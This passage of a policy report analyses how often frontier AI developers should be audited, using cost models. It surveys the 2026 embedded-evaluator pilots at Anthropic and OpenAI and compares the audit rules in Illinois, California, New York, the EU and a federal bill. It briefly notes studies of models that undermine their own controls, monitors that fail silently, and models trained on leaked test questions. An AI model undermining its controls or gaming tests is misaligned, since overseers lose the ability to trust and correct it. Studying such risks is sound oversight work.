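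Another way to keep developers from saving up changes is to audit the changes after release. *Regulating Algorithms* (Gillis, Nelson and Spiess, 2024) compares auditing before and after release in a model of a lender that uses an algorithm to make credit decisions. The lender always prefers a risky algorithm. The regulator prefers it too when the economy will probably do well, but wants a cautious one when the lender's data show that a downturn is certain.

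In the worked example with the lender, the regulator's benefit is 2 with no regulation and 2.75 if the lender always makes the choice the regulator wants. Auditing before every release achieves this but costs c each time, so it is worthwhile only if c is below 0.75. The regulator can get the same behaviour by auditing only when the lender has used the risky algorithm and a downturn has followed. A lender that obeys will be in that position a quarter of the time through bad luck, so the expected cost is c/4, and auditing is worthwhile if c is below 3. If the developer in the first example also paid for an audit only a quarter of the time, its expected K would fall from $3 million to $0.75 million and it would release every three months.

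Review after release works in the example because the regulator sees every bad outcome and can impose a large enough penalty. Gillis and colleagues recommend enforcing the rules before release when the regulator has limited ability to punish the firm later and conditions after release are very uncertain. Frontier AI often fits that description, because the harm may be hidden, permanent or more than the developer could pay for. Review after release suits changes whose faults show up quickly and do limited damage, particularly if the developer can restore the previous version within hours.

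*Certified Safe* (2024) proposes that a regulator approve each frontier AI model before release and continue to test it and inspect the company afterwards. The proposal is based on the way the US aviation regulator certifies new types of aircraft. A developer that changed a model because it failed a test would have to repeat a large sample of the tests already done. The report therefore advises against such changes where possible, and suggests that developers may prefer to restrict how the model is used.

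### Which changes should need a new audit?

The simplest way to reduce bundling is to require a submission only when the model has changed substantially. The definition of a substantial change should compare the new model with the last version that passed a full audit, so that the developer cannot avoid a submission by splitting its work into smaller updates. In the hacking example, the second four-point update would bring the total to eight points and require a submission.

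Some changes increase the danger without changing the model. If a developer gives a model access to the internet or offers it to a million more people, its score on the hacking test may stay the same. The definition must therefore cover tools, safeguards and users as well as test scores. Somebody other than the developer should also check a random sample of the changes the developer calls minor.

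### How many attempts should a developer get?

A limit on resubmissions stops an unsafe model from getting through by luck, but it can also block a safe model that fails by mistake. Suppose an unsafe model has a 5% chance of passing each audit, a safe one has a 10% chance of failing, and the results are independent:

| Attempts allowed | Chance that an unsafe model passes | Chance that a safe model never passes |
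|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 10% |
| 2 | 10% | 1% |
| 3 | 14% | 0.1% |
| 10 | 40% | Almost zero |

On these numbers, a second attempt helps honest developers a lot, while a third helps them little and gives an unsafe model another chance to pass. A limit on attempts needs a shared record of failures, or the developer can start again with a new auditor. It also needs a definition of a new model, so that a trivial change does not reset the count. A developer that has found and repaired the fault deserves another attempt, but it should have to show the auditor what it changed and why the earlier test failed.

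Charging more for each resubmission would be a weaker remedy. It would discourage small companies with safe models more than large ones with unsafe models, and it would increase K, which encourages bundling.

### A faster route for safety fixes

A separate, quick review would stop safety fixes from waiting for other changes. *Certified Safe* recommends something close to this for models already in use. The developer would tell the regulator when it planned to retrain a model to remove a newly discovered danger. The model would normally stay available, and the regulator would repeat a sample of the tests. The size of the sample would depend on the size of the change.

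In the earlier example, the fault would do $8 million of harm during the three months the fix had to wait. A two-week quick review would prevent about $6.8 million of that. A developer that bears a tenth of the harm would save almost $0.7 million, so it would pay $200,000 for the quick review but not $3 million for an ordinary submission.

Developers may label other changes as safety fixes, or a real fix may cause a new fault, as retraining did in the X-ray models. The quick route should therefore cover only changes that leave the model's tools and permitted uses the same, and the auditor should be able to send doubtful cases to full review. The next full audit should also compare the model with the last fully audited version, to examine the combined effect of all the fixes made since.

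## When is the cost of an audit not a fixed charge per submission?

In the formulas so far, every audit costs the same K and every unit of testing costs the same c. Real costs often don't follow this pattern. A second audit can cost much less than the first, and a team that works inside a company costs about the same whether it makes ten checks or a hundred.

### What audits actually cost

Auditors charge no fee for some of the deepest audits. Transluce, a non-profit research lab, agreed in November 2026 to spend six weeks inside OpenAI assessing the company's own tests for deception and similar behaviour. Transluce accepts no payment for this work, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. OpenAI supplies computing, devices and desks, but the published terms don't give their value. METR also charges no fee. When a developer does pay, the public rarely learns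 how much because the contract is usually confidential. The cost ranges that Brundage and colleagues give for their four assurance levels are guesses rather than records of what developers paid.

Staff time is easier to count. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces that six of its people will work inside OpenAI for four months, a total of two person-years. If each person costs $400,000 a year with overheads (an invented figure), the team costs $800,000, excluding computing and OpenAI's own staff time. By contrast, the review of the Hugging Face incident used only 18 person-days on site but about $400,000 of computing credits.

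Some auditors' budgets have grown quickly. METR reported in August 2026 that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months. On the guesses above, that would pay for at least 118 limited audits, although METR will also spend it on measuring capabilities and investigating incidents. But in *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, a CNBC article reposted by Formosa Deportiva, the computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian says that evaluators still lack a viable business model.

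Other industries have better records of compliance costs. O'Keefe and Frazier (2026), in *Automated Compliance and the Regulation of AI*, cite an estimate that the average firm spends 1.34% of its labour costs on tasks related to regulation. They also cite a 2014 US government report in which environmental impact statements cost between $250,000 and $2 million each and took 1,675 days on average. Those costs are close to the guesses for AI audits, but no AI developer would wait four and a half years to release a model.

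O'Keefe and Frazier separate the cost of paperwork from the cost of changing a product to meet a standard. Only the cost of checking belongs in K, since a developer would have to repair the same faults however it learned of them. Counting repairs in K will make audits look too expensive.

### When a repeat audit costs less than the first

An auditor that returns to a company already has a contract, accounts and working test software, and may have evidence it can reuse. For its 2025 review of Anthropic's pilot risk report, METR used time-horizon measurements it had made for other purposes and internal documents Anthropic had already written. According to *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, developers that have built outside evaluations into their release process already have much of the infrastructure, so auditing another model costs less and disrupts less.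 Both examples show why a repeat audit can cost less, but neither measures the saving.

Suppose preparation costs S once and each audit afterwards costs K. The developer pays S whatever the interval between audits, so S affects only whether to start auditing, not how often to audit.

Suppose the preparation costs S = $5 million, each audit costs K = $500,000, and λh, the yearly growth in the cost of undetected faults, is $16 million as before. The best interval is three months, and audits and faults together cost $4 million a year. If nobody audited and each fault lasted a year before someone noticed it, faults would cost $16 million a year. Auditing therefore saves $12 million a year, and the preparation pays for itself in five months. If λh were only $1 million, yearly audits would be best, but the preparation would never pay for itself because audits and faults would together cost $1 million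 a year, no less than faults would cost without audits.

An auditor's preparation also goes out of date, because accounts lapse, staff leave and the developer changes the software that serves its models. Suppose a repeat audit costs $500,000 within two months of the last one and $2 million after that. Auditing every two months then costs $4.3 million a year in total, while the best schedule with longer gaps costs $8 million. In this case the auditor should return before its access lapses, even though two months is slightly shorter than the interval the square-root rule gives.

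Lower repeat costs also favour smaller audits, as in the earlier scope example. An auditor can save even more by testing only what has changed, if the list of changes is correct. Such audits would never find a fault in a part that everyone believes is unchanged, so the auditor still needs to repeat the full audit occasionally.

### When longer tasks make tests more expensive

An audit costs more when it has to test a model on longer tasks. To find out whether a model can do a week's work, an auditor needs tasks that take a person a week. Someone has to design these tasks, and skilled people often have to attempt them for comparison. If three people, each paid $100 an hour, attempt every task, a hundred one-hour tasks cost $30,000 and a hundred 40-hour tasks cost $1.2 million. If an auditor lengthened its tasks as fast as METR's time horizon has grown since 2023, the cost of human comparisons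 would rise about sevenfold each year.

Several audits can share the cost of designing tasks and paying people to attempt them. Running the tasks and grading the results cost money for every audit, which raises c. If c rises from $0.5 million to $2 million in the earlier scope example, with K at $1 million, the best audit shrinks from three units to two, the interval lengthens from 6 months to about 7.3, and the total rises from $10.1 million to $16.3 million a year.

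Models that can do longer tasks may also do more harm. If λh quadrupled as well, the best interval would fall to 3.7 months and the total would double again, to $32.7 million. Rising test costs alone are therefore a poor reason to audit less often.

Auditors can avoid some of this expense by reading records of models' past work. Transluce will receive many transcripts from OpenAI's earlier training and evaluation runs. But records can't show how a model would behave in a situation that has never come up, and someone still has to read them. Brundage and colleagues expect automation and shared infrastructure to lower audit costs, but add that rising stakes may justify spending the savings on more computing.

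### The 2026 pledges to embed evaluators

On September 12, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with access close to that of its own risk staff. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised the same.

Anthropic announced in October that six METR employees had started on those terms. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) describes three tiers of evaluator and places only METR in the top one. Groups in the lowest tier, such as SecureBio, do narrow reviews and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Middle-tier groups see more and can publish without permission.

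OpenAI's agreements with four assessors, which it announced in November, are narrower. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, assessors will see some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, including source code, monitoring systems and versions of models saved during training. Each has its own subject:

| Assessor | What it will examine |
|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models try to undermine their own or their successors' alignment or controls, and whether anyone would notice |
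| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, in which a model learns from rewards; how well the company's monitoring works |
| Transluce | Whether OpenAI's own alignment tests are good enough |
| Goodfire | The internal workings of models during training, mainly to help OpenAI's researchers |

Apollo and Transluce both work under substantial limits. UA.News' *OpenAI to embed six Apollo researchers to assess AI safety* reports that Apollo's access covers only agreed claims, models and periods, and only employees whom OpenAI selects. Apollo can publish information from conversations with staff only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Transluce can ask for more access, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it. Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although the safety committee of the OpenAI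 Foundation's board will receive its complete findings.

Mowshowitz argues that these terms may satisfy the voluntary White House accord that leading US developers signed in September, but fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce itself says its access is not comparable to "employee-level" access, which supports his argument.

### What a standing cost changes

An embedded team has a fixed annual cost. Suppose a team of six costs $3 million a year and each check adds only $20,000 (both figures are invented). With λh at $16 million, the square-root rule gives a check every 18 days. The total is $3.8 million a year, compared with $8 million for the best schedule of separate audits at $2 million each.

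An embedded team is cheaper in this example whenever λh is above about $2.8 million a year. For a small developer with λh of $1 million, a separate audit every two years would cost $2 million a year in total, while an embedded team would cost $3.2 million. In 凤凰网's *Anthropic提议引入“银行式监管”，专家：评估员无权叫停AI* (2026), a Chinese summary of a CNBC article, banking-law expert Julie Andersen Hill says that continuous supervision is expensive and that large firms can absorb the cost more easily than small competitors.

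OpenAI's pilots only partly fit this pattern because they end after a fixed period, and the parties must then agree on new terms. Transluce and OpenAI intend to follow their pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027, but have not settled the details. During a pilot, an extra check is cheap only if the agreed access covers it, because any other check requires another negotiation and so incurs much of K again.

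### Attention as the limit

When each additional check costs almost nothing, the team's time limits how many it can make. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs says in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks*. He expects the METR team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with internal documents.

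A rough calculation partly supports him. Six people working 220 days a year have 1,320 days between them. If half of that goes on reading and meetings, and a check takes five days of someone's time, the team can make 132 checks a year. Spread over 40 systems and practices, that is little more than three checks of each, so the team could not check most of them every 18 days.

If the number of checks is limited, the team minimises the damage from faults by dividing them among areas in proportion to the square root of each area's λh. With 120 checks and two areas, one with four times the λh of the other, the best split is 80 and 40. An equal split would lead to 11% more damage, and so would a split of 96 and 24, which is in proportion to λh.

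### Independence and power

An evaluator that spends years inside a company may come to trust the people it is checking. Hill points out that critics often accused bank supervisors of being too close to the banks, and that supervision did not prevent major failures. If familiarity reduced the chance that a check finds a fault from 90% to 50%, faults would last about two and a half times as long with the same time between checks. Rotating staff would help, but each newcomer would have to learn the company's systems.

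Financial dependence on a developer creates a similar risk. Anthropic pays Accenture to evaluate it, though Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better. Brundage and colleagues note that financial auditors often treat a client as a threat to independence once it supplies 10% or 15% of their fees. To stay below those limits, an evaluator with a $3 million contract would need total fees of more than $20 million to $30 million. Few evaluators that specialize in frontier AI are likely to earn that much.

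Evaluators that refuse developers' money can still have ties to one another. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, argues that many evaluators belong to one network that shares charitable funders and personnel. One METR board member, for example, was previously a founding adviser to Transluce. Bak-Coleman is openly hostile to the network's concern about existential risk, but anyone can check these connections. They weaken the assumption that two evaluators will miss different faults.

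Evaluators also depend on employees who feel free to talk. While OpenAI was still finalising its contracts, it fired three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them believe they were fired for how they communicated with outside evaluators, which OpenAI disputes. One of the two said that former colleagues were afraid to speak. If that is true, an evaluator would learn less from each interview.

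Even a good embedded team can only investigate and report, whereas bank supervisors can stop a line of business, restrict growth or, in extreme cases, close a bank. Hill considers this a fundamental difference, because a company can ignore an evaluator's conclusions. In the formulas, a fault stops doing damage soon after an audit finds it. But if the company does nothing about the fault, more frequent audits don't reduce the damage.

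### Can continuous checks replace a deep review?

Continuous auditing makes even more of the cost a standing one by having software do the checking. *Continuous AI Assurance Still Starts With a Point in Time* (Brown, 2026) describes a method that the European standards body ETSI published in January 2026. Experts first turn the rules a system must meet into measurements and pass marks. Software then repeatedly collects evidence, compares it with the pass marks, reports the result and follows up problems. A certification body can use the results to renew or withdraw what the standard calls a living certificate.

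Brown disagrees that this makes periodic audits unnecessary. The monitoring software might measure the wrong thing or use a pass mark that is too low, and its own checks cannot reveal either mistake. The ETSI method therefore requires people to review and approve the measurements before monitoring starts and again after any significant change. Brown runs a company that sells audits, so he benefits if readers agree, but the standard's requirements support him.

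Defenders of continuous auditing can reply that a deep review goes out of date quickly. The Australian financial regulator APRA made this criticism in 2026, when it found that few of the firms it examined continuously monitored their AI systems. Brown accepts the criticism and argues that monitoring should follow the AI system, while a less frequent, independent review examines the monitoring.

Suppose monitoring immediately finds the faults that account for 80% of λh, and only a $2 million deep review can find the rest. Under the square-root rule, the best interval between deep reviews then lengthens from 6 months to about 13. At 99%, it lengthens to five years.

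That last figure holds only if the monitoring never breaks. Suppose it fails silently once every ten years on average, and only a deep review would reveal the failure. Faults would then accumulate unseen until the next review, and the best interval between reviews would drop from five years to about 18 months. Very good monitoring justifies fewer deep reviews, but even a small chance that it has stopped working is enough to justify keeping them fairly frequent.

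### When one audit delays another

Auditors with the right skills are scarce, so an audit of one developer may postpone an audit of another. Small increases in demand can cause long delays. Suppose a team can complete 20 audits a year on average, requests arrive at random and some audits take much longer than others. The standard queueing formula gives these average waits:

| Requests per year | Average wait before an audit starts |
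|---|---|
| 16 | 2.4 months |
| 18 | 5.4 months |
| 19 | 11.4 months |

A developer that requests an extra audit ignores most of the delay it causes, because other developers do most of the extra waiting. If the auditor cannot hire, it should divide its time by risk, using the same square-root split that an embedded team uses between areas. Booking dates in advance would also shorten the queue, since much of the waiting comes from requests that arrive together. This is another reason to schedule large audits and to set aside some time for small surprise checks.

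Secrecy makes the shortage worse. Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that METR staff who work with Anthropic on other projects have no access to the embedded team's work. This protects Anthropic's information, but the team can't easily borrow a colleague when it gets busy. Strict conflict-of-interest rules shrink the pool of auditors further, because many experts have worked for AI companies or hold shares in them. Brundage and colleagues suggest that recent employees could do narrow technical work under a lead auditor who holds no direct stake in the company.

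If scarcity doubles the price of all auditors' time, and K and c consist mostly of that time, the best interval lengthens by 41% and the best scope stays the same. If only the specialists who run tests become more expensive, c rises relative to K and each audit should include less testing. Neither adjustment helps if developers withhold access. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluation may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on decisions.

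### When tests wear out

A test loses value once the developer knows its contents. The developer may train a model on the questions, deliberately or by accident, and the model may then pass without being any safer. Suppose reusing a set of tests lowers the detection probability from 90% to 72%. Faults would then last about 45% longer. With audits every six months and λh at $16 million, the extra damage is about $1.1 million per audit, so a fresh set of tests is worth buying if it costs less than that.

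How tests wear out determines the best response:

- If one audit exposes the whole set, the cost of replacing it becomes part of K, and audits should be larger and further apart.
- If an audit exposes only the questions it uses, each question adds to c, and audits should use fewer. An auditor with 1,000 private questions could draw 200 at random each time and complete five audits before running out.
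- If models outgrow the tests after a year whether or not anyone uses them, replacement is a standing cost. The auditor might as well use the tests often.

Brundage and colleagues want developers to promise not to look at, keep or train on private tests without the auditor's consent. They also suggest adding canary data, which is distinctive text that would help an auditor detect whether a model had trained on the tests. Running tests where neither side can see the other's secrets would be better protection. Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute have tried this with software from OpenMined, but only on small systems that were not in commercial use.

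Embedded evaluators are at particular risk of revealing their tests to the developer, because they often work on its machines. Transluce can use some of its own tests at OpenAI, which might reveal them. But much of its pilot consists of reviewing OpenAI's tests, which doesn't use up any of Transluce's own.

### When audits tire the people being audited

The burden on safety staff that the internal-audit paper warns of may raise the fault rate, but its effect on the best interval between audits is not obvious.

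Suppose the number of extra faults is proportional to the number of audits a year, and quarterly audits would double the fault rate. In the worked example with $2 million audits, the best interval is still six months, but the total cost rises from $8 million to $10 million a year. More frequent audits cause more faults but shorten each one, so the extra faults add the same $2 million a year at any audit frequency.

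Now suppose the burden grows with the square of the number of audits, because staff can cope with a few but fall behind when there are many. If quarterly audits again double the fault rate, the best interval lengthens from 6 months to 6.7. Even fairly severe fatigue therefore has a modest effect on how often to audit. It matters more for how auditors work, since they can reduce it by reusing existing documents, as METR did, and by combining requests that would go to the same person.

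The internal-audit paper also suggests scheduling reviews of different subjects so that they avoid critical moments in a release. Its case rests on professional experience and argument, not on measurements of staff fatigue.

### When AI does the auditing

O'Keefe and Frazier predict that AI will do much of the work of complying with regulation. It could run evaluations, compile reports on the results, watch for security incidents and prepare notices to regulators. They expect some cost to remain, whereas the law professor Paul Ohm thinks most of the burden will disappear.

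The effect on audits depends on which cost falls. In the scope example with K at $1 million, suppose automation cuts c from $0.5 million to $0.1 million but doesn't change the cost of contracts and access. The best audit grows from three units to four, and the interval shortens from 6 months to 4.7. If automation also cuts K to $0.2 million, the best audit remains at the original three units and the interval falls to 2.6 months.

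O'Keefe and Frazier also propose automatability triggers, under which a regulation takes effect only once AI can bring the cost of compliance below a set level. This would protect small companies from expensive rules, but it would also delay the benefits of auditing. In the worked example, six-monthly audits at $2 million each save $8 million a year compared with letting each fault last a year, so waiting a year for a lower price would lose that $8 million.

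Automated auditors also need checking. The investigators of the Hugging Face incident found that the AI models helping them were credulous, and Brown warns against treating one unaudited AI system's approval of another as proof. People can recheck a random sample of the automated auditor's work. If 5% of the cases it passes are failures, a person who rechecks 59 passed cases has a 95% chance of finding at least one failure. Those rechecks cost about the same whether the software has run 1,000 tests or a million, so they add a new fixed cost.

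### Effects of each cost pattern

| Cost pattern | Effect on interval | Effect on scope | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat audits cost less | Shorter, set by the repeat cost | Smaller repeats after a full first audit | Moderate. METR has reused evidence, but the size of the saving is uncertain |
| Tests become more expensive | Longer, unless risk rises too | Fewer tests | Moderate for longer tasks; the effect on cost is a calculation |
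| Embedded team with a standing cost | Much shorter, until attention runs out | Many small checks | Early. The arrangements at Anthropic and OpenAI began or were agreed in autumn 2026 |
| Continuous automated checks | Deep reviews further apart | Deep reviews examine the monitoring and what it misses | Moderate. The ETSI method requires both; the intervals are calculations |
| Scarce auditors | Longer, especially for low-risk developers | Unchanged, or smaller if only testing costs more | Good that skills are scarce; weak on the length of delays |
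| Tests wear out with use | Longer if each audit exposes the whole set | Fewer questions if only those used are exposed | Expert judgement from Brundage and colleagues |
| Audits tire staff | Little change, or slightly longer | Fewer separate requests and interviews | Weak. The internal-audit paper offers argument, not measurement |
| Automation | Shorter | Larger if only testing becomes cheaper | A forecast by O'Keefe and Frazier; better evidence that automated auditors make mistakes |

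## What do current laws and company policies require, and do their intervals make sense?

Illinois is the first US state to require outside audits of frontier AI developers, starting in 2028. Under most other rules, developers assess their own risks and publish some of the results. Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) includes the California and New York laws and parts of the EU's AI Act in that group.

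The table compares the main laws and policies as of December 2026. None of them lets an outside auditor hold back a model, so none creates a full release audit.

| Instrument | Trigger | Interval | Scope | Who checks and who pays | Status |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Illinois Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act | Yearly revenue above $500 million | Yearly | Compliance with the act; internal controls | Independent auditor, whom the developer may pay | Law; audits from 2028 |
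| California SB 53 | Same revenue threshold | Every three months, or another reasonable schedule | Summaries of risk from internal use | The developer; no audit duty | In force |
| California SB 813 and AB 1405 | A company chooses to have an audit | None | Controls needed to comply with state law; AI risks | Registered or state-designated auditor; the company usually pays | Signed September 2026; registry opens in 2027 |
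| California Executive Order N-9-26 | None | None | Faster start for the two laws above; advice on embedding auditors | No audit duty | Advice due November 16, 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | New or changed model; passage of time | Yearly review of the safety plan | The developer's own plan and risk assessments | The developer; no audit duty | Takes effect January 1, 2027 |
| Federal FRONTIER Act, large developers | Over three years, revenue above $50 million and AI spending of at least $1 billion | Yearly | Compliance with the developer's own plan | Independent auditor, whom the developer may pay | Bill |
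| Federal FRONTIER Act, very large developers | Over three years, revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion | At least every six months, and after some changes | Whether the plan and safeguards are adequate | Licensed auditor that the developer retains | Bill |
| White House accord | A company signs it | None that binds | Internal controls | Outside auditor; no legal rule on payment | Voluntary; signed September 2026 |
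| EU Code of Practice | Release, change or passage of time | Six-monthly reports on the most capable models | Large-scale risks from a model | The developer, usually with outside evaluators; the developer pays most costs | Voluntary way to meet binding duties |

### The yearly audit in Illinois

Illinois's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, which the governor signed in July 2026, covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A developer of such a model must have a yearly audit if it and its affiliates had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year.

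The developer must publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and follow it. The auditor reports whether the developer has substantially complied with these and related duties. The auditor also assesses the developer's internal controls, including whether the responsible managers have enough authority. The act doesn't require the auditor to test a model or to judge whether the plan would keep people safe. The audit mostly covers governance, for which the internal-audit paper also proposed a yearly baseline.

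Other duties in the act have shorter intervals. A developer must publish a report when it releases a new or substantially modified model, and send the state a summary of its assessments of risk from internal use every three months or on another reasonable schedule. It has 72 hours to report a critical safety incident, or 24 if someone is in imminent danger. But the developer supplies all this information, and the auditor may not check it until months later.

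The wording may also allow gaps longer than a year. It requires a developer to "annually retain" an auditor but sets no maximum time between audits. If "annually" means once per calendar year, a developer could have one audit in January 2028 and the next in December 2029, 23 months later.

The auditor gets unredacted versions of everything the developer publishes under the act, and any other material it reasonably needs. The developer may restrict note-taking and copying, or require the auditor to read documents on the developer's premises. These precautions protect secrets, but they add to the fixed cost, K, and leave less time for auditing.

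Under the act, the auditor must recommend improvements where it finds material deviations, and the developer must publish a redacted copy of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it. The developer doesn't have to adopt the recommendations, but the state can penalise it for failing to follow its own plan.

The act's maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one. As the earlier example showed, a $1 million fine cannot deter a breach worth $5 million a month, so deterrence would have to come from publicity, customers and the risk of lawsuits under other laws.

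### Disclosure in California and New York

Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has required large developers to publish a safety plan, review it yearly and send the state regular summaries of catastrophic risk from their internal use of models. New York's RAISE Act imposes similar duties from January 2027. Latham & Watkins find that neither law requires an audit like the one in Illinois. Developers must report incidents within 15 days in California and 72 hours in New York, according to Mondaq.

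No independent party has to check a quarterly summary, so it isn't equivalent to a quarterly audit. A regulator could still use it to decide what to examine, for instance if a developer reports that it has given a more capable model access to its own research systems.

In September 2026 California passed two laws about auditors, which Mondaq describes as the first state rules on who may conduct AI audits. From 2029, AB 1405 will require anyone who sells audits of compliance with California's AI rules to register with the state. An auditor may not assess its own earlier work, or assign anyone to an audit who worked for the developer in the previous 12 months and was responsible for what is being audited. SB 813 creates a voluntary higher tier, the independent verification organisation, for auditors that can show expertise in AI risk.

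Neither law requires a developer to have an audit. SB 813 would let a court consider an audit if someone sues over harm from the model, which gives developers an incentive to have one. The audit would not be conclusive, so its value to the developer is hard to predict. If being audited cut expected legal losses by $1 million a year, a developer paying $2 million per audit would want at most one every two years. That calculation would leave out harm to people who never sue.

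SB 813 could also make later audits cheaper because it requires the state to let auditors and companies reuse work done for substantially similar requirements, after a check for gaps. Governor Newsom's Executive Order N-9-26 brought forward parts of both laws and asked for advice on placing auditors inside frontier companies.

### The federal bill

The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) would require large developers to undergo a yearly audit of whether they follow their own safety plans. Very large developers would also need a licensed organisation to assess continuously whether those plans and safeguards are adequate. A developer with a weak plan could pass the yearly audit by following it, but should fail the continuous assessment.

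The licensed auditor would choose how often to report, based on how severe the risks are and how they change, but could leave no more than six months between reports. If the auditor judged that new capabilities or a material change had made an earlier conclusion invalid, it would have seven days to report. The Commerce Department could order an extra assessment at any time, for example after a serious incident or a substantial modification.

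This design combines a maximum interval with triggers, as recommended in the square-root analysis. It also gives the auditor standing access, so the auditor does not have to wait for the developer to announce a change.

Deadlines after an assessment are short too. The developer would have 14 days to describe how it had addressed or planned to address the recommendations, and the auditor would have another seven to judge whether that was enough. An auditor that found an imminent catastrophic risk would have to refer it to the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours. The Secretary could suspend the model's development or use, but the auditor could not.

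Penalties would reach $1 million per violation, and each day would count as a separate violation. A 30-day breach could therefore cost the developer $30 million. If the breach gained the developer $5 million, a one-in-six chance of being caught would be enough to deter it. Illinois's maximum penalty is fixed, so it does not rise with the length of a breach.

The audit intervals in the proposed federal bill have already changed once. Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) describes a June draft that required audits every six months for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. The July bill kept the six-month maximum interval only for very large developers and required a yearly compliance audit for the others.

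The bill's requirements may change again. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) records its referral to committee on July 23. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that co-author Jay Obernolte hoped in September for a November hearing. By December, co-author Lori Trahan was rewriting the bill. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) reports that her version would add audit requirements for AI systems that help build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not yet agreed to the changes.

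The rewrite also matters for Illinois because the bill, as introduced, would stop states from imposing new audit duties on AI developers, which could end the Illinois requirement before the first audit. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that Trahan's November outline would instead keep more protective state laws. Another Democrat, Ted Lieu, is drafting his own bill on testing and audits.

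Democrats won both houses of Congress in November, but the scope and timing of any AI law are uncertain under divided government, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). Speakers at a December panel also doubted that Congress would pass a comprehensive law within a year (Keith, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*, 2026).

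The White House accord is already in place. Six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, signed it on September 29, 2026. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee. It has no legal force, so a company that skipped its audit would risk embarrassment but no fine.

### The European code

The EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, combines several intervals. The code is voluntary, but developers can use it to show that they meet binding duties under the AI Act. A developer that breaks those duties can be fined up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with turnover of $20 billion, the maximum fine would be $600 million.

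A developer that signs the code's safety chapter does a full risk assessment before it releases a model in the EU. It also runs lighter evaluations, such as automated tests, at trigger points it sets in advance. The trigger points can depend on time, training compute, stage of development, the number of users, or the tools and computing power available to the model. The lighter evaluations don't have to meet the standards for a full assessment, so their fixed cost can be much lower.

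The developer must update its report to the EU's AI Office when it has reason to think that its case for the model's safety no longer holds. If a planned change would undermine that case, the developer must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. It must also update the reports on its most capable models at least every six months. It can skip this regular update if the model hasn't changed, if a more capable model will replace it within a month, or if the model is at least as safe as one the developer has already assessed.

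Outside evaluators normally take part in the full assessment. The code again makes an exception for a model that is similarly safe to an earlier one, and another for a developer that searches early for qualified evaluators but finds none.

The exemption for similar models saves K on small updates, but it could allow the gradual decline that Feng and colleagues found in medical software. The code limits this risk by normally requiring the comparison model to have had a full assessment. The new model must also score at most negligibly higher on relevant tests of dangerous capability and have no known difference likely to increase the risk. The developer still decides first whether a model qualifies, so an outside auditor should check some of the exemptions it claims.

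### What developers promise

Developers' early policies set intervals by effective compute, the amount of computing used in training adjusted for improvements in methods. Later versions rely more on time, new capabilities or release decisions.

| Developer | Early rule | What replaced it | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2023: after each fourfold increase in effective compute, and every three months | Since February 2026: a risk report every three to six months | Its own staff; outside reviewers in some cases |
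| OpenAI | 2023: after each doubling of effective compute | Since April 2025: before major releases and after significant changes in capability or deployment | Its own staff and an internal safety group; outsiders when it considers them necessary |
| Google DeepMind | 2024: after each sixfold increase in effective compute, and every three months of fine-tuning progress | Since September 2025: at a model's first external release, then after meaningful new capabilities or a material gain in performance | Its own staff; outsiders when it considers them appropriate |

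When a compute multiple triggers each evaluation, the time between evaluations depends on how fast a company scales up. If effective compute grows tenfold a year, it doubles every 3.6 months, quadruples every 7.2 and rises sixfold every 9.3. If growth slows to threefold a year, those intervals lengthen to about 8, 15 and 20 months.

Compute-based triggers also miss dangerous changes that need no large training run, such as new tools or longer thinking time. The three-month limits in Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's early policies partly covered this gap. Anthropic lengthened its limit to six months in 2024 and later adopted its present system of risk reports.

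Among company reports, Anthropic's risk reports now follow the calendar most closely. If the fixed cost of an audit, K, is $2 million, an interval of three to six months is best when λh is between $16 million and $64 million a year. But a risk report is the company's own assessment, and it is audited only when an outside group such as METR reviews it.

The policies of OpenAI and Google DeepMind respond better to major changes but give less protection against gradual ones, because each company has to notice that a change is significant before its policy requires a new assessment. OpenAI's rule may also change, since Axios reported in August 2026 that the company would rewrite its safety rules after the Hugging Face incident.

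A law can make a company's own promises enforceable. The Illinois act penalises a large developer that breaks its own plan, but the developer can rewrite the plan as long as it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. A company that had promised quarterly evaluations could therefore switch to yearly ones. Enforcing a company's promises may also encourage it to make vague ones, unless someone also judges whether the plan is adequate.

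### Working backwards from a yearly audit

The square-root rule can show what a lawmaker would have to believe for a given interval to be the best one. Rearranged, it becomes:

λh = 2K/T²

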